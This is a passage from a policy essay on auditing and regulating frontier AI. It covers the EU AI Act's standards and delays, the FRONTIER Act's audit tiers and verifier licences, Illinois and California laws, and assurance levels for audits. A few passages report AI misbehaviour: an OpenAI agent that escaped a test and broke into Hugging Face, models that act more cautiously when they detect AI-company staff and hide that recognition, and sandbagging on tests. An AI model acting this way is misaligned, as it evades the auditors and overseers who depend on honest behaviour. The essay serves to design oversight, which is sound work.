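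This delay helped postpone the law's high-risk duties. The Commission gave the missing standards as a main reason for the postponement when it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, and it also cited the slow appointment of national authorities. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point for market surveillance, which was due in August 2025.

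The proposal would have started the duties some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were ready, with final deadlines in case that never happened. Parliament and the member states kept only the final deadlines. The duties for the uses listed in Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products moved by a year, to 2 August 2028.

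Fixed dates were the better choice because, under the original proposal, a committee with many company employees on it could have delayed the companies' legal duties by working slowly. Companies had a reasonable complaint, since preparing for a duty is expensive when nobody can say what will satisfy it. But job applicants will wait 16 months longer for protection because voluntary standards were not ready. The Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver, and these carry the same presumption of conformity. Using that power earlier might have allowed a shorter delay.

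### From a legal phrase to a test

Much of the Act does not describe anything a laboratory could measure. Schnitzer and colleagues split its rules for high-risk systems into 87 separate requirements and had four people with backgrounds in AI classify them. Only a minority directly addressed a source of risk specific to AI, such as incomplete training data. Most required a process or a document. One, for example, requires the instructions for use to include the developer's contact details. A developer with good records can meet many of these requirements even if its product is unsafe.

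Even a requirement that concerns a technical risk needs several more decisions before anyone can test it. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), whose company Eticas audits AI systems, go through all of these decisions for one risk in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*. They start with Article 15(5), which requires high-risk systems to have protection against "confidentiality attacks", among other things.

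They first narrow this phrase to one risk, the leaking of personal information, and then to the case where someone enters personal data into a conversation with the model and the model later reveals it to another person. Their measure is the share of attempts in which the model reveals the data. They apply it to published results for a March 2023 version of GPT-4, which researchers had tested with email addresses under three conditions. In two of them, the prompt included examples of the model giving out an address, which encouraged it to do the same.

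| Examples in the prompt | Attempts in which the model revealed the address | Severity, from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 |
| One | 51% | 4 |
| Three | 84% | 5 |

The last step is to assign a grade from A to E based on the worst result. A severity of 5 gives an E. Eticas also labels the problem "systemic" because at least two results have a severity of 3 or more.

The three results average 45%, which hides the most useful finding. The model withholds the address when asked directly but reveals it after very light manipulation. A company that ran only the first test could truthfully report a perfect score.

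The severity scale involves a value judgement that the Act does not make. For this kind of leak, the highest severity starts at 60%. For personal data that a model has memorised from its training, it starts at 30%, because the people concerned may not know that the model has their data. A result of 51% would therefore have a severity of 4 for this kind of leak and 5 for memorised data. Both thresholds are defensible, and so is the view that a single leaked medical record is serious whatever the rate.

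Galdon Clavell and colleagues call the severity bands a first attempt and use the published results as a stand-in for a live audit. They keep the equivalent figures for their other risks private. A second auditor could start from the same article, choose different examples and cut-offs, and give the same model a C. A harmonised standard could set a public test and scale for everyone, but somebody would still have to decide which grade counts as a breach of the law.

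### Who gets to write the rules

The most common objection to codes and standards is that the companies they bind have too much say in them. Developers had their own workshops with the experts drafting the EU code. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks, but the final version mentions non-discrimination only as an example to consider. Lobbying may have caused the change, but another possible reason is that discrimination is less closely tied to the most advanced models. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that more than half the members of the standards committee came from companies or consultancies.

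Defenders reply that these people know how the systems work. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) argues that the code turns the Act's general requirements into concrete standards that will probably make companies' practices safer. As with developer-led assessment, knowing how the systems work qualifies people to design tests but not to decide how much risk is acceptable. Carey objects that the Act lets private companies decide what systemic risk means in practice. The code's four compulsory risks partly meet this objection, but developers still set the thresholds.

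Public participation is also weak. Standards committees meet for years, and small charities can rarely pay someone to attend. Until recently, people often had to buy a standard to read it. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ordered the Commission to give access to several harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety, because they form part of EU law. A public consultation could focus on value judgements, such as how often a hiring tool should be allowed to leak an email address, and leave the sampling method to the committee.

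Technical documents age quickly. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 developers, and warned that hundreds of models might cross the Act's computing threshold within a few years. They recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. The EU can revise a code without passing a new law, which is an advantage over putting tests in the Act.

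The code also requires "state-of-the-art" methods but names few of them, so that it stays current. This wording will last longer than a named test, but it gives developers less certainty and inspectors less to check. A short list of required tests, revised every year, would be easier to enforce, and developers could still add newer methods.

The last defence of these documents is that they are voluntary, so a poor standard need not stop a company from using a better method. In practice, a company that departs from them loses the benefit of the presumption of conformity or the code and has to defend every choice. The Commission also advises non-signatories to explain how their measures differ from the code, so even a company that rejects it will have to justify its measures largely by comparison with the code.

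## Audits that go deeper as the stakes rise

A developer can publish a good framework and not follow it, or follow a bad one. An outside auditor can detect either problem, but a law that requires audits has to settle which developers need one, what question the auditor must answer and how thorough the audit should be. Coverage and depth are separate choices, so the biggest companies don't necessarily get the most thorough audits. A law could send an auditor to every large developer for a week of reading, or place a team inside a single company for years. The FRONTIER Act covers in detail which developers need audits and what question auditors must answer, but leaves depth mostly to later rules and the auditors.

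### The FRONTIER Act's size tiers

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives sorts developers of frontier models by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | None |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Yearly compliance audit and continuing adequacy assessment |

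A company must meet both figures to enter a tier, and its affiliates' money counts. The calculation starts again on the first day of each month. Once the system is running, a company that enters a higher tier has 90 days to hire its auditor or verifier.

In a compliance audit, a third party checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its own framework. The auditor must describe any material departure and the reason for it, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the executives in charge of the framework have the power to carry it out. The audit report also covers the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

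In an adequacy assessment, a licensed verifier judges whether the company's framework, governance and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough, regardless of what the framework promises. The assessment covers both released models and those used only by the company's staff. The verifier decides how often to report based on the risk, but must report at least every six months. It must name any weaknesses it finds and recommend corrections. The report goes to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, which makes it harder for the company to soften criticism before the Under Secretary sees it.

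Compliance auditors and verifiers both have a right to see records and systems and to talk to staff. The developer can restrict an auditor's note-taking and copying, and can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. It has less freedom with a verifier, because its security rules must be "narrowly tailored" and the verifier must report any material limit on access.

### Passing one and failing the other

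Suppose a very large developer promises in its framework to test every new model with 200 questions about making biological weapons, and to add stronger filters if a model answers more than 70% correctly. Its next model answers 62% correctly. The company files the results, the responsible executive signs the release form, and the company releases the model with its ordinary filters. A compliance auditor would find that the paperwork was in order and that the developer had kept its promise.

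The verifier's staff examine the same release. They let the model search the web and try each question several times, as a determined user would, and it answers 81% correctly. They also find a laboratory trial in which an older model that had scored only 55% helped novices get much further, so the 70% threshold was too high to begin with. They report a material weakness, although the developer broke none of its promises.

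A developer can also depart from its framework without endangering anyone, for example by stopping outside testing after 25 days instead of the promised 30 on a model too weak to do harm. The auditor should still report it, because a company that cuts testing short on a harmless model may do the same with a dangerous one.

It makes sense to require compliance audits of more companies than adequacy assessments, because auditors with the same records should mostly agree on whether a test took place, while verifiers can easily disagree about how much risk is too much. But the bill requires recommendations from the compliance auditor only on how to comply better, so an auditor who thought the 70% threshold reckless would have no duty to mention it. For developers in the middle tier, nobody outside the company would have that duty, unless the Under Secretary's minimum requirements for frameworks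 ruled out such thresholds in advance.

### Company size as a proxy for risk

Using a company's finances to decide how deeply to audit it has practical advantages. Training a leading model costs a great deal, so the biggest spenders probably have the most capable models. A regulator can read a company's accounts before anyone has tested the model, and the model can't distort them by underperforming on tests. Large companies also tend to have more users, so a fault can do more harm, and they can afford the audit.

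The revenue figure is harder to defend. A start-up that had spent $12 billion on research and earned $40 million would fall into the lowest tier and need no audit, even if it had the most capable model in the world. Few customers could misuse its model, but the model could escape the company's control or be stolen even if the company had sold nothing. A conglomerate with a mediocre frontier model could face every duty in the bill. Congress could drop the revenue test and lose very little, because a threshold of $1 billion in AI spending already spares university laboratories and ordinary start-ups.

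In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose defining the frontier by capability rather than spending, because capability is more closely related to risk. They count a general-purpose system as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. As an illustration, they suggest deeper audits for companies that in the past year produced a system within three months of the best at the time.

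This would catch the start-up. But like the AI Act's comparison with the most advanced models, it would drop a model from the class once rivals overtook it, and a developer can influence its own test scores. A mixture would probably work best, with a financial threshold determining who gets an audit by default and an official able to move a developer up a tier on evidence of what its models can do. The European Commission has a similar power over models below its computing threshold, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't give the Under Secretary one.

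### The Illinois audit law

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, but otherwise largely follows the California and New York laws. California may come under pressure to do the same. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends the approach of California's SB 53, trusting companies to manage risks while officials check their claims, but concludes that the state will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

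Illinois's SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has a single tier for audits. It covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, regardless of how much they spend on AI. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years would need an audit in Illinois but not under the federal FRONTIER Act. One with $100 million in yearly revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would need only the federal audit.

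The Illinois audit is a slightly broader compliance audit than the FRONTIER Act's, in which the auditor compares the company's conduct with its framework. The Illinois auditor also checks compliance with the other duties in the same part of the law, such as covering ten required topics in the framework, publishing a report on each new model and not misleading anyone about catastrophic risk. If a chief executive told reporters that none of the company's models had reached a danger threshold, but internal tests showed that one had, the auditor should report it, but would not have to judge whether the threshold was a good one.

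The two texts have nearly identical rules on auditor independence. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The required contents of the audit report are also almost the same.

Illinois is weaker on access. The FRONTIER Act gives the auditor a right to materials, records, personnel and systems, while the Illinois law mentions only materials. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. In Chiodo's experience, an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and auditors mainly need access to people. An Illinois developer could hand over everything the law requires and still refuse to let the auditor ask an engineer why a test was repeated.

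Audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first crosses the revenue threshold if that is later. The duty to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so the first auditors may examine documents that are a few weeks old. The law does not set a date by which auditors must finish. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit beforehand.

Those audits might never happen in this form. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists SB 315 among the state laws that the FRONTIER Act is meant to override. Illinois has offered a gentler solution. Its emergency management agency can recognise federal audit rules that are at least as strict and let developers comply by following those.

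### Four levels of assurance

Neither law specifies how deep an audit must go. Both require the compliance auditor to follow generally accepted methods and best practices, which hardly exist yet for frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to fill this gap. At each higher level, auditors spend longer, get more access and take less on trust. Several of them work for organisations that test AI models and would get more business if governments adopted the scheme. But the levels are useful even to someone who doubts that companies need so much auditing, because an auditor who uses them has to state how much confidence a favourable finding justifies.

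| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | What the auditors cannot rule out | Feasible (estimate of January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model; its written reasoning; some internal documents | Standard danger tests; limited attempts to get round safeguards; interviews with key staff | Abilities that only skilled testers can draw out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | Already |
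| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Part of the model's internals; versions without safeguards; samples of training logs; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the developer's tests; looking for sandbagging; checking that the audited model is the one in use | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, computing records and relevant internal messages | Continuous monitoring; review of major decisions as the company makes them | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties | Perhaps early 2027 |
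| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, including tamper-evident logs and physical sites | Unannounced inspections; tests of chips for tampering; several separate audit teams | Entirely new tricks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Perhaps late 2027 |

Suppose a developer tells its auditors that none of its models can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, but an unreleased model in its research department can. AAL-1 auditors would find nothing wrong, because they rely on the company's word about which models exist and would test only the models they were shown. Their engagement is so light that some other industries' standards would not count it as an audit.

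At AAL-2, the auditors interview people in safety, security, policy and product teams, so they might hear about the research model by accident. They would probably miss it if managers had told everyone to keep quiet. They would catch a developer that had run a test five times and reported only the best result.

AAL-3 auditors can detect a secret training run without being told about it, by looking for missing computing power. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they can perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. If the company's records explain only 1.9 × 10^26, the missing 1.2 × 10^26 are enough to train a frontier model. Some chips may have been idle, but the company has to show that. At a company with a million such chips, the same training run would be less than 4% of the total, so the accounting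 would have to be very precise.

A company determined to cheat could falsify the records, so AAL-4 auditors check the hardware itself, arrive without notice and offer rewards to employees who reveal hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues took the idea from arms control and think such audits might one day be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China. For now, they recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

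These levels are separate from the FRONTIER Act's tiers and from its two kinds of check. A compliance auditor could work at AAL-3, tracing every promised test back to the original logs, while a verifier could judge adequacy at AAL-1, after three weeks of reading some documents and using a chatbot. The bill would give verifiers enough access for AAL-2 and, in places, AAL-3, but nothing requires them to use all of it. The Under Secretary must write minimum requirements for adequacy assessments and could specify a level in them.

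### Were the readiness estimates right?

The estimate for AAL-1 was unlikely to be wrong, because a few such audits had already taken place by January 2026. According to Brundage and colleagues, one of the first was by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work.

The estimate for AAL-2 looks optimistic. It depended on companies investing in ways to protect their trade secrets during audits and on auditors standardising their methods. In September 2026, Krywko reported that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings, with redactions for security, legal privilege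 and proprietary information. Such access would go beyond AAL-1 if the proposal were carried out.

In early December, the White House published dates it had agreed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company will hire an external auditor by 31 December, but the pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The companies have until 31 January to put minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls in place, so some auditors may start before there are standards to check. Since an AAL-2 audit takes months, an auditor hired at the end of December is unlikely to finish one before spring 2027.

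The mid-2026 estimate for AAL-2 was about feasibility, so a late start doesn't prove that it was impossible by then. Companies may not have wanted it. The estimate for AAL-3 depended on large investments beginning soon. AAL-3 requires computing records that are hard to forge and auditors who stay for years, and early 2027 now seems too soon for that to be normal practice anywhere.

### How an accurate audit can mislead

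An auditor can be right about one model and still give readers the wrong idea of the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. The most obvious way to make this error is to audit the best-behaved product. A developer has many models besides its famous chatbot, including research models that only its staff use and versions with fewer safeguards for particular customers. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 had escaped from a test, so an auditor who looked only at released products could have given the company a clean report the week before.

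A company can also change the settings after the auditors leave. Suppose the auditors find that a filter misses 1% of attempts to get dangerous instructions. Two weeks later, customers complain that it blocks harmless chemistry homework, so an engineer loosens it, and it now misses 8%. The model is the same one the auditors tested, but their report is badly out of date. New tools, longer memory or different hidden instructions can have a similar effect.

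A system can be unsafe even when each of its parts seems safe. A model may refuse to attack a company's network but agree to write a program that scans for open connections, another that guesses passwords and a third that copies files. An agent that splits the work into such requests could combine the programs into an attack. Conversely, a model that looks alarming on its own may be fairly safe behind strict controls.

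The last of the four errors concerns security. A developer may protect its public service well but its research computers badly. A thief who copied the model's weights could run it without the filters the auditors tested. At least two frontier developers have already had AI research secrets stolen.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company: its models and software, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. This is right in principle, but expensive. Requiring auditors to list what they did not see would improve audits at little cost. If readers know that the auditors tested three released models and no internal ones, they can judge how far the finding goes. The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to describe the limits on their work, and compliance auditors to describe the information they reviewed, which is nearly as good.

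Models may also behave differently when auditors are present. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously and after longer reasoning, Krywko reported. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, so an auditor reading the reasoning would not notice that recognition.

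Chiodo's answer is to sample the model's behavior when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary conversations doesn't reveal new dangers before they cause harm. Both are right, because deliberate tests can look for an ability that nobody has used yet, while samples of real use can show whether the model behaves as well with customers as it did with the auditors. An AAL-1 auditor can normally use only the tests.

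### Costs and staff

Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost about $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits could cost several million dollars a year. They stress that these figures are rough, and automation might lower the costs.

The companies could afford the audits even if the true figures were several times higher. A developer that only just qualifies as large under the FRONTIER Act spends an average of $333 million a year on AI, so a $600,000 audit would add less than 0.2% to that spending. For one that only just qualifies as very large, $5 million a year would add 0.15%. The bigger burden on the company may be the time its senior engineers spend answering the auditors' questions.

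Finding the auditors is harder. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because it can't audit a role for which it has no expert. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, an AAL-1 budget would pay for eight people for roughly six to thirteen weeks. Eight people could run a good set of tests on one model, but they could not match the range of expertise in a company that trains models, secures data centres and studies biological weapons. Auditors can subcontract parts of the work to specialists, which uses scarce experts more efficiently but doesn't increase their number. The FRONTIER Act lets verifiers do this as long as they remain responsible for the result.

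Deeper audits also bring auditors closer to the people they are judging. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, called the idea of embedding evaluators in AI companies "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Auditors who work and socialize with the engineers may become reluctant to embarrass them, but they will also learn things that no visitor would. Rotating the staff while keeping the same audit firm would preserve some independence and some inside knowledge, although it would require even more experts.

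### When a yearly audit comes too late

Suppose a developer breaks a promise in its framework on 2 January 2028, the day after audits begin in Illinois. An auditor who reviews the whole of 2028 starts work in January 2029 and takes three months. The developer publishes the report 30 days later. The public learns of the breach at the end of April 2029, almost 16 months after it happened, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

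That is a serious weakness for checks on particular models. It matters less for things that change slowly, such as who can stop a release or whether staff feel able to object, and an auditor who returned every month would learn little new about them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and accidents when they occur, and monitor settings and behaviour automatically and continuously. A finding would lapse if the facts behind it changed.

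The FRONTIER Act partly takes this approach for very large developers. If a verifier concludes that a new ability or a material change to a model means an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must send a supplemental report within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident or to check whether another assessor can reproduce a result.

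The seven days begin only when the verifier reaches its conclusion, and the verifier may not know that anything has changed. The bill entitles the verifier to information on request but does not expressly require the developer to tell it about a change beforehand. The Under Secretary could add that requirement by regulation.

Someone also has to decide which changes matter. A new model does and a corrected spelling mistake in the chatbot's instructions does not, but Brundage and colleagues found no agreement on the cases in between. A company that adjusts its settings 20 times a week makes about a thousand changes a year, too many for auditors to review by hand. But auditors could run 1,000 attacks against the filter every night. A filter that misses 1% would let about ten through. If the alarm were set to go off at 20, chance alone would trigger it roughly once a year. If an engineer loosened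 the filter so that it missed 8%, about 80 attacks would get through and the alarm would go off the first night. If it missed 2%, the alarm would go off about every second night. People would still have to keep adding new kinds of attack.

Developers in the FRONTIER Act's middle tier would have only the yearly audit, as would all developers covered by the Illinois law. Between audits, Illinois relies on the companies' own reports: one with each new model, a summary every three months of any assessment of risks from internal use, and notice of serious incidents within 72 hours. The state could improve on this fairly cheaply by having the auditor check each new frontier model within, say, 60 days of release and review the company's governance only at the yearly audit.

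## Licensing the organisations that assess developers

At present almost anyone can set up as an AI auditor, and a developer that has to hire one can choose whoever seems easiest to please. Under a licensing law, a government agency checks an auditor's staff, methods and independence before the auditor may assess anyone, and can revoke the licence later. The agency supervises a few auditors and leaves most of the testing to them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* suggests that policymakers increasingly see this as "a middle ground between company self-assessment and direct government review".

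### Regulatory markets

The best-known case for licensing is *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They argue that legislatures and agencies lack the specialist knowledge to turn public demands into workable rules for AI. Companies that regulate themselves have this knowledge but do not answer to voters. Hadfield and Clark therefore propose licensed private regulators whose business is overseeing developers.

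Under this plan, the government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents for self-driving cars. It licenses private regulators that can show their way of overseeing developers will achieve those results. Every developer must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.

Letting companies choose their regulator is meant to produce better methods of regulation. Suppose one private regulator makes car companies fill in long monthly forms, while another reads data from the cars automatically and spots faults sooner. If both keep accidents below the limit, car companies will prefer the second because it wastes less of their time. The first must then improve or lose customers, a pressure that government agencies rarely face.

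Competition could just as easily reward a regulator for being lenient. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking results and withdrawing licences from regulators that miss their targets. The plan therefore works only if officials can measure those results and are willing to put a regulator out of business. It also needs enough private regulators to give developers a real choice, and enough developers that no regulator depends on one customer.

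Self-driving cars could plausibly meet these conditions, but frontier AI mostly doesn't. Catastrophes are so rare that officials could not tell a lenient verifier from a good one by counting them, and a handful of developers would be the only customers. Officials licensing verifiers for frontier AI therefore have to judge them by their methods, which requires some of the expert work that the market was supposed to spare the government.

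Paying private regulators only for the violations they catch can backfire, according to a mathematical model in *Both Eyes Open* (Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, 2023). Companies learn to behave when a regulator is watching closely, so the regulator catches nothing, earns nothing and stops investing in better detection. The paper recommends that the government pay regulators unless it discovers that they missed a violation they should have caught. This result is theoretical, but following the recommendation in practice would require somebody to repeat part of the regulators' work to find out what they missed.

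### How California's SB 813 shrank

California came close to trying a voluntary version of this idea with SB 813, a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney that Fathom sponsored. It was introduced in 2025 as a bill on how long occupational therapists must keep records, before McNerney replaced its contents. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the summaries of each version.

In the first AI version, the Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. Applicants would have had to submit a plan for keeping risks acceptable, covering dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape control. Once designated, an organisation would have certified models and applications that met its requirements, and decertified any that stopped meeting them. Developers would have had a reason to volunteer for certification,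 because it would have helped them in injury lawsuits.

| Version | Who would choose the assessors | What the assessors would do |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Attorney General | Certify models and applications as acceptably safe |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | Carry out risk plans that the commission had received |
| June 2026 | A state agency, using a new commission's criteria | Judge whether a system goes well beyond the legal minimum |
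| Enacted, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Audit the controls that a company needs to comply with state law |

Amendments removed the help in lawsuits in January 2026 and the commission in August. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that no seven commissioners could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. TechNet, a trade association, warned of conflicting standards in different states. Both objections appear in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the June version. The Chamber's objection to the commissioners was reasonable, though working groups of specialists could have done most of the technical work.

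The Senate passed the commission version by 31 votes to 7 and later approved the final version by 37 to 0. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write application requirements, criteria for choosing independent verification organisations, and procedures for suspending them. It sets no date for designating the first organisation and does not require developers to hire one.

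Applicants must still list their benchmarks, metrics and methods. The agency must consider whether they can assess risks, employ experts and manage conflicts of interest, but it no longer has to approve a plan that ensures acceptable risk. The state now only lists organisations that seem qualified to assess models, whereas before it backed a verifier's judgement that a model was safe.

Even a list could be useful, because a hospital, an insurer or a future law could require an auditor from it. Industry groups opposing an earlier auditing bill had called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", with no common procedures or rules of professional conduct. The committee took such remarks to mean that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of a system for deciding who may carry them out. If that is right, SB 813 will remove a good argument against requiring audits.

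A companion law goes further by requiring anyone who sells the kind of audit these laws cover to join a state registry from 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors. But legislators weakened the rules on independence. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only stops them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor could give a company a favourable report and apply for a job there days later.

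### Virginia's study and Minnesota's bill

Virginia's legislature also scaled back a licensing bill. As introduced, SB 384 would have let verifiers apply for a licence from the state's information technology agency, according to VPAP's *SB384* (2026). The legislature amended the bill to order a study instead. The amended version passed by 84 votes to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other, Fathom (2026) reported when the governor signed it in April.

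The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* requires a commission of legislators to examine, among other things, whether the level of risk can be measured and what a licensing system would cost. These are sensible questions, since a licence means little if nobody can measure what the licensee is supposed to check. But the state budgeted only $25,000, less than a tenth of the estimated price of the lightest frontier audit. The report was due by 1 November 2026. A few days earlier, the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* said legislators should be considering a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study worked as intended.

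Minnesota's bill, introduced in March 2026, is closer to the original Californian plan. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026), an applicant would name the risks it wants to verify and propose its own definition of an acceptable level for each, with metrics and targets. The state's commerce commissioner could license it for only the risks its plan handles well. A verifier good at testing for cyberattacks but weak on biology could therefore get a licence for cyberattacks alone. This uses scarce specialists well, and is better than assuming one organisation can judge everything.

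Letting applicants define acceptable risk is less attractive. Two verifiers could hold licences for the same risk with different definitions, and a developer would have a reason to choose the verifier with the looser one. The commissioner could prevent this by insisting on a common definition, but the bill doesn't require the commissioner to do so.

The bill also has a strange rule that requires the commissioner to revoke a verifier's licence if a system it verified causes material harm of the type the verifier was meant to keep at an acceptable level. Suppose a verifier sets the acceptable level for driving software at one serious crash per 100 million kilometres. Verified cars that stay exactly at that limit will have about ten serious crashes in a billion kilometres, and the first would be grounds for revocation. The commissioner may let a verifier correct the problem first, but in this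 case there would be nothing to correct, so verifiers would learn to avoid popular products.

### The FRONTIER Act's licence

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, is the most detailed of these measures and the only one that would require developers to use a licensed verifier. The requirement would apply only to very large frontier developers. An earlier draft by the same two sponsors would have applied it to all large frontier developers.

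An applicant for a licence would submit a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan must set out:

- the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods the applicant will use to judge a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards;
- how it will recommend corrections and check that the developer makes them;
- how it will keep its methods up to date as frontier models change;
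- which subcontractors it will use, and how well qualified its staff and theirs are.

Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to "ensure" that the models it assesses achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation. No plan could meet the second requirement if it were read literally, because a verifier can only recommend changes, which a developer can ignore. The Under Secretary would presumably ask instead whether the plan is good enough to detect inadequate safeguards. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on each licence.

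Licensing is also a form of regulatory approval of methods, but the official approves the verifier's methods instead of the developer's. A bank supervisor examines a model that the bank built to calculate its own capital requirement, and the bank gains from a low result, whereas a verifier does not gain directly from a low estimate of a developer's risk. The official also has fewer methods to review, and a verifier that uses the same tests on several developers produces comparable results.

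Refusing a verifier is also easier than refusing a developer. If the official rejects a verifier's plan, developers can hire another verifier and no product has to leave the market.

The weak point is that developers could read the approved plans before choosing a verifier. Suppose one licensed verifier tests for biological risk by watching novices work in a laboratory for three months, and another uses 500 written questions. A developer in a hurry will choose the second. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements for assessments would have to rule out the written test, because approving each plan separately would not make the plans equally strict.

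### Losing the licence

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence on any of six grounds. Four are fairly ordinary: a misleading plan, a serious failure to follow it, a change that compromises the verifier's independence, and a failure to meet its other duties under the bill.

The fifth ground applies if models the verifier assessed fail to achieve acceptable levels of mitigation. The verifier can keep its licence by showing that it identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction, and that the models fell short because the developer did not act. This is fairer than Minnesota's rule because it punishes poor assessment rather than bad luck. But it could encourage defensive reports. A verifier that lists 200 possible weaknesses will almost certainly have included the one that later matters, but the developer and the Under Secretary will struggle to see which are urgent.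 Officials could discourage this by requiring verifiers to rank their findings.

The last ground for revoking a licence is that new technology has made the verifier's methods obsolete. This ground is unusual, but it is a good one for AI. A verifier might be licensed to look for signs of deception in a model's written reasoning, and newer models might no longer reveal them there. Its staff could then follow the approved plan perfectly and learn nothing about whether a model is deceptive. Without this ground, the verifier could keep using the method until its licence expired.

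However, revocation is a harsh remedy for an outdated test, and a verifier could lose its licence for admitting that it has one. Minnesota's bill has a better procedure, which lets a verifier change its methods as soon as it notifies the commissioner, who then has six months to reject the change. The federal bill leaves room for rules on corrective action, so the Under Secretary could adopt a similar procedure and keep revocation for verifiers that refuse to update.

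A threat to revoke a licence also has to be believable. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books, as proof that one fraud can destroy an auditor. But that collapse left four large accounting firms, and in 2005 one of them, KPMG, admitted to helping clients evade taxes through illegal shelters. Prosecutors settled for $456 million instead of taking the firm to trial, and many observers thought they feared reducing the four firms to three. If the United States had only two licensed AI verifiers, an Under Secretary would feel the same reluctance to revoke a licence.

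### When the developer picks and pays

Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would "retain" its own verifier. The bill does not specify who pays, but a company normally pays for the services it retains. The Under Secretary would write the conflict-of-interest rules, which must require verifiers to report their funding sources and check their staff for conflicts. California's law explicitly allows a verifier to be paid reasonable market rates by the company it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the result.

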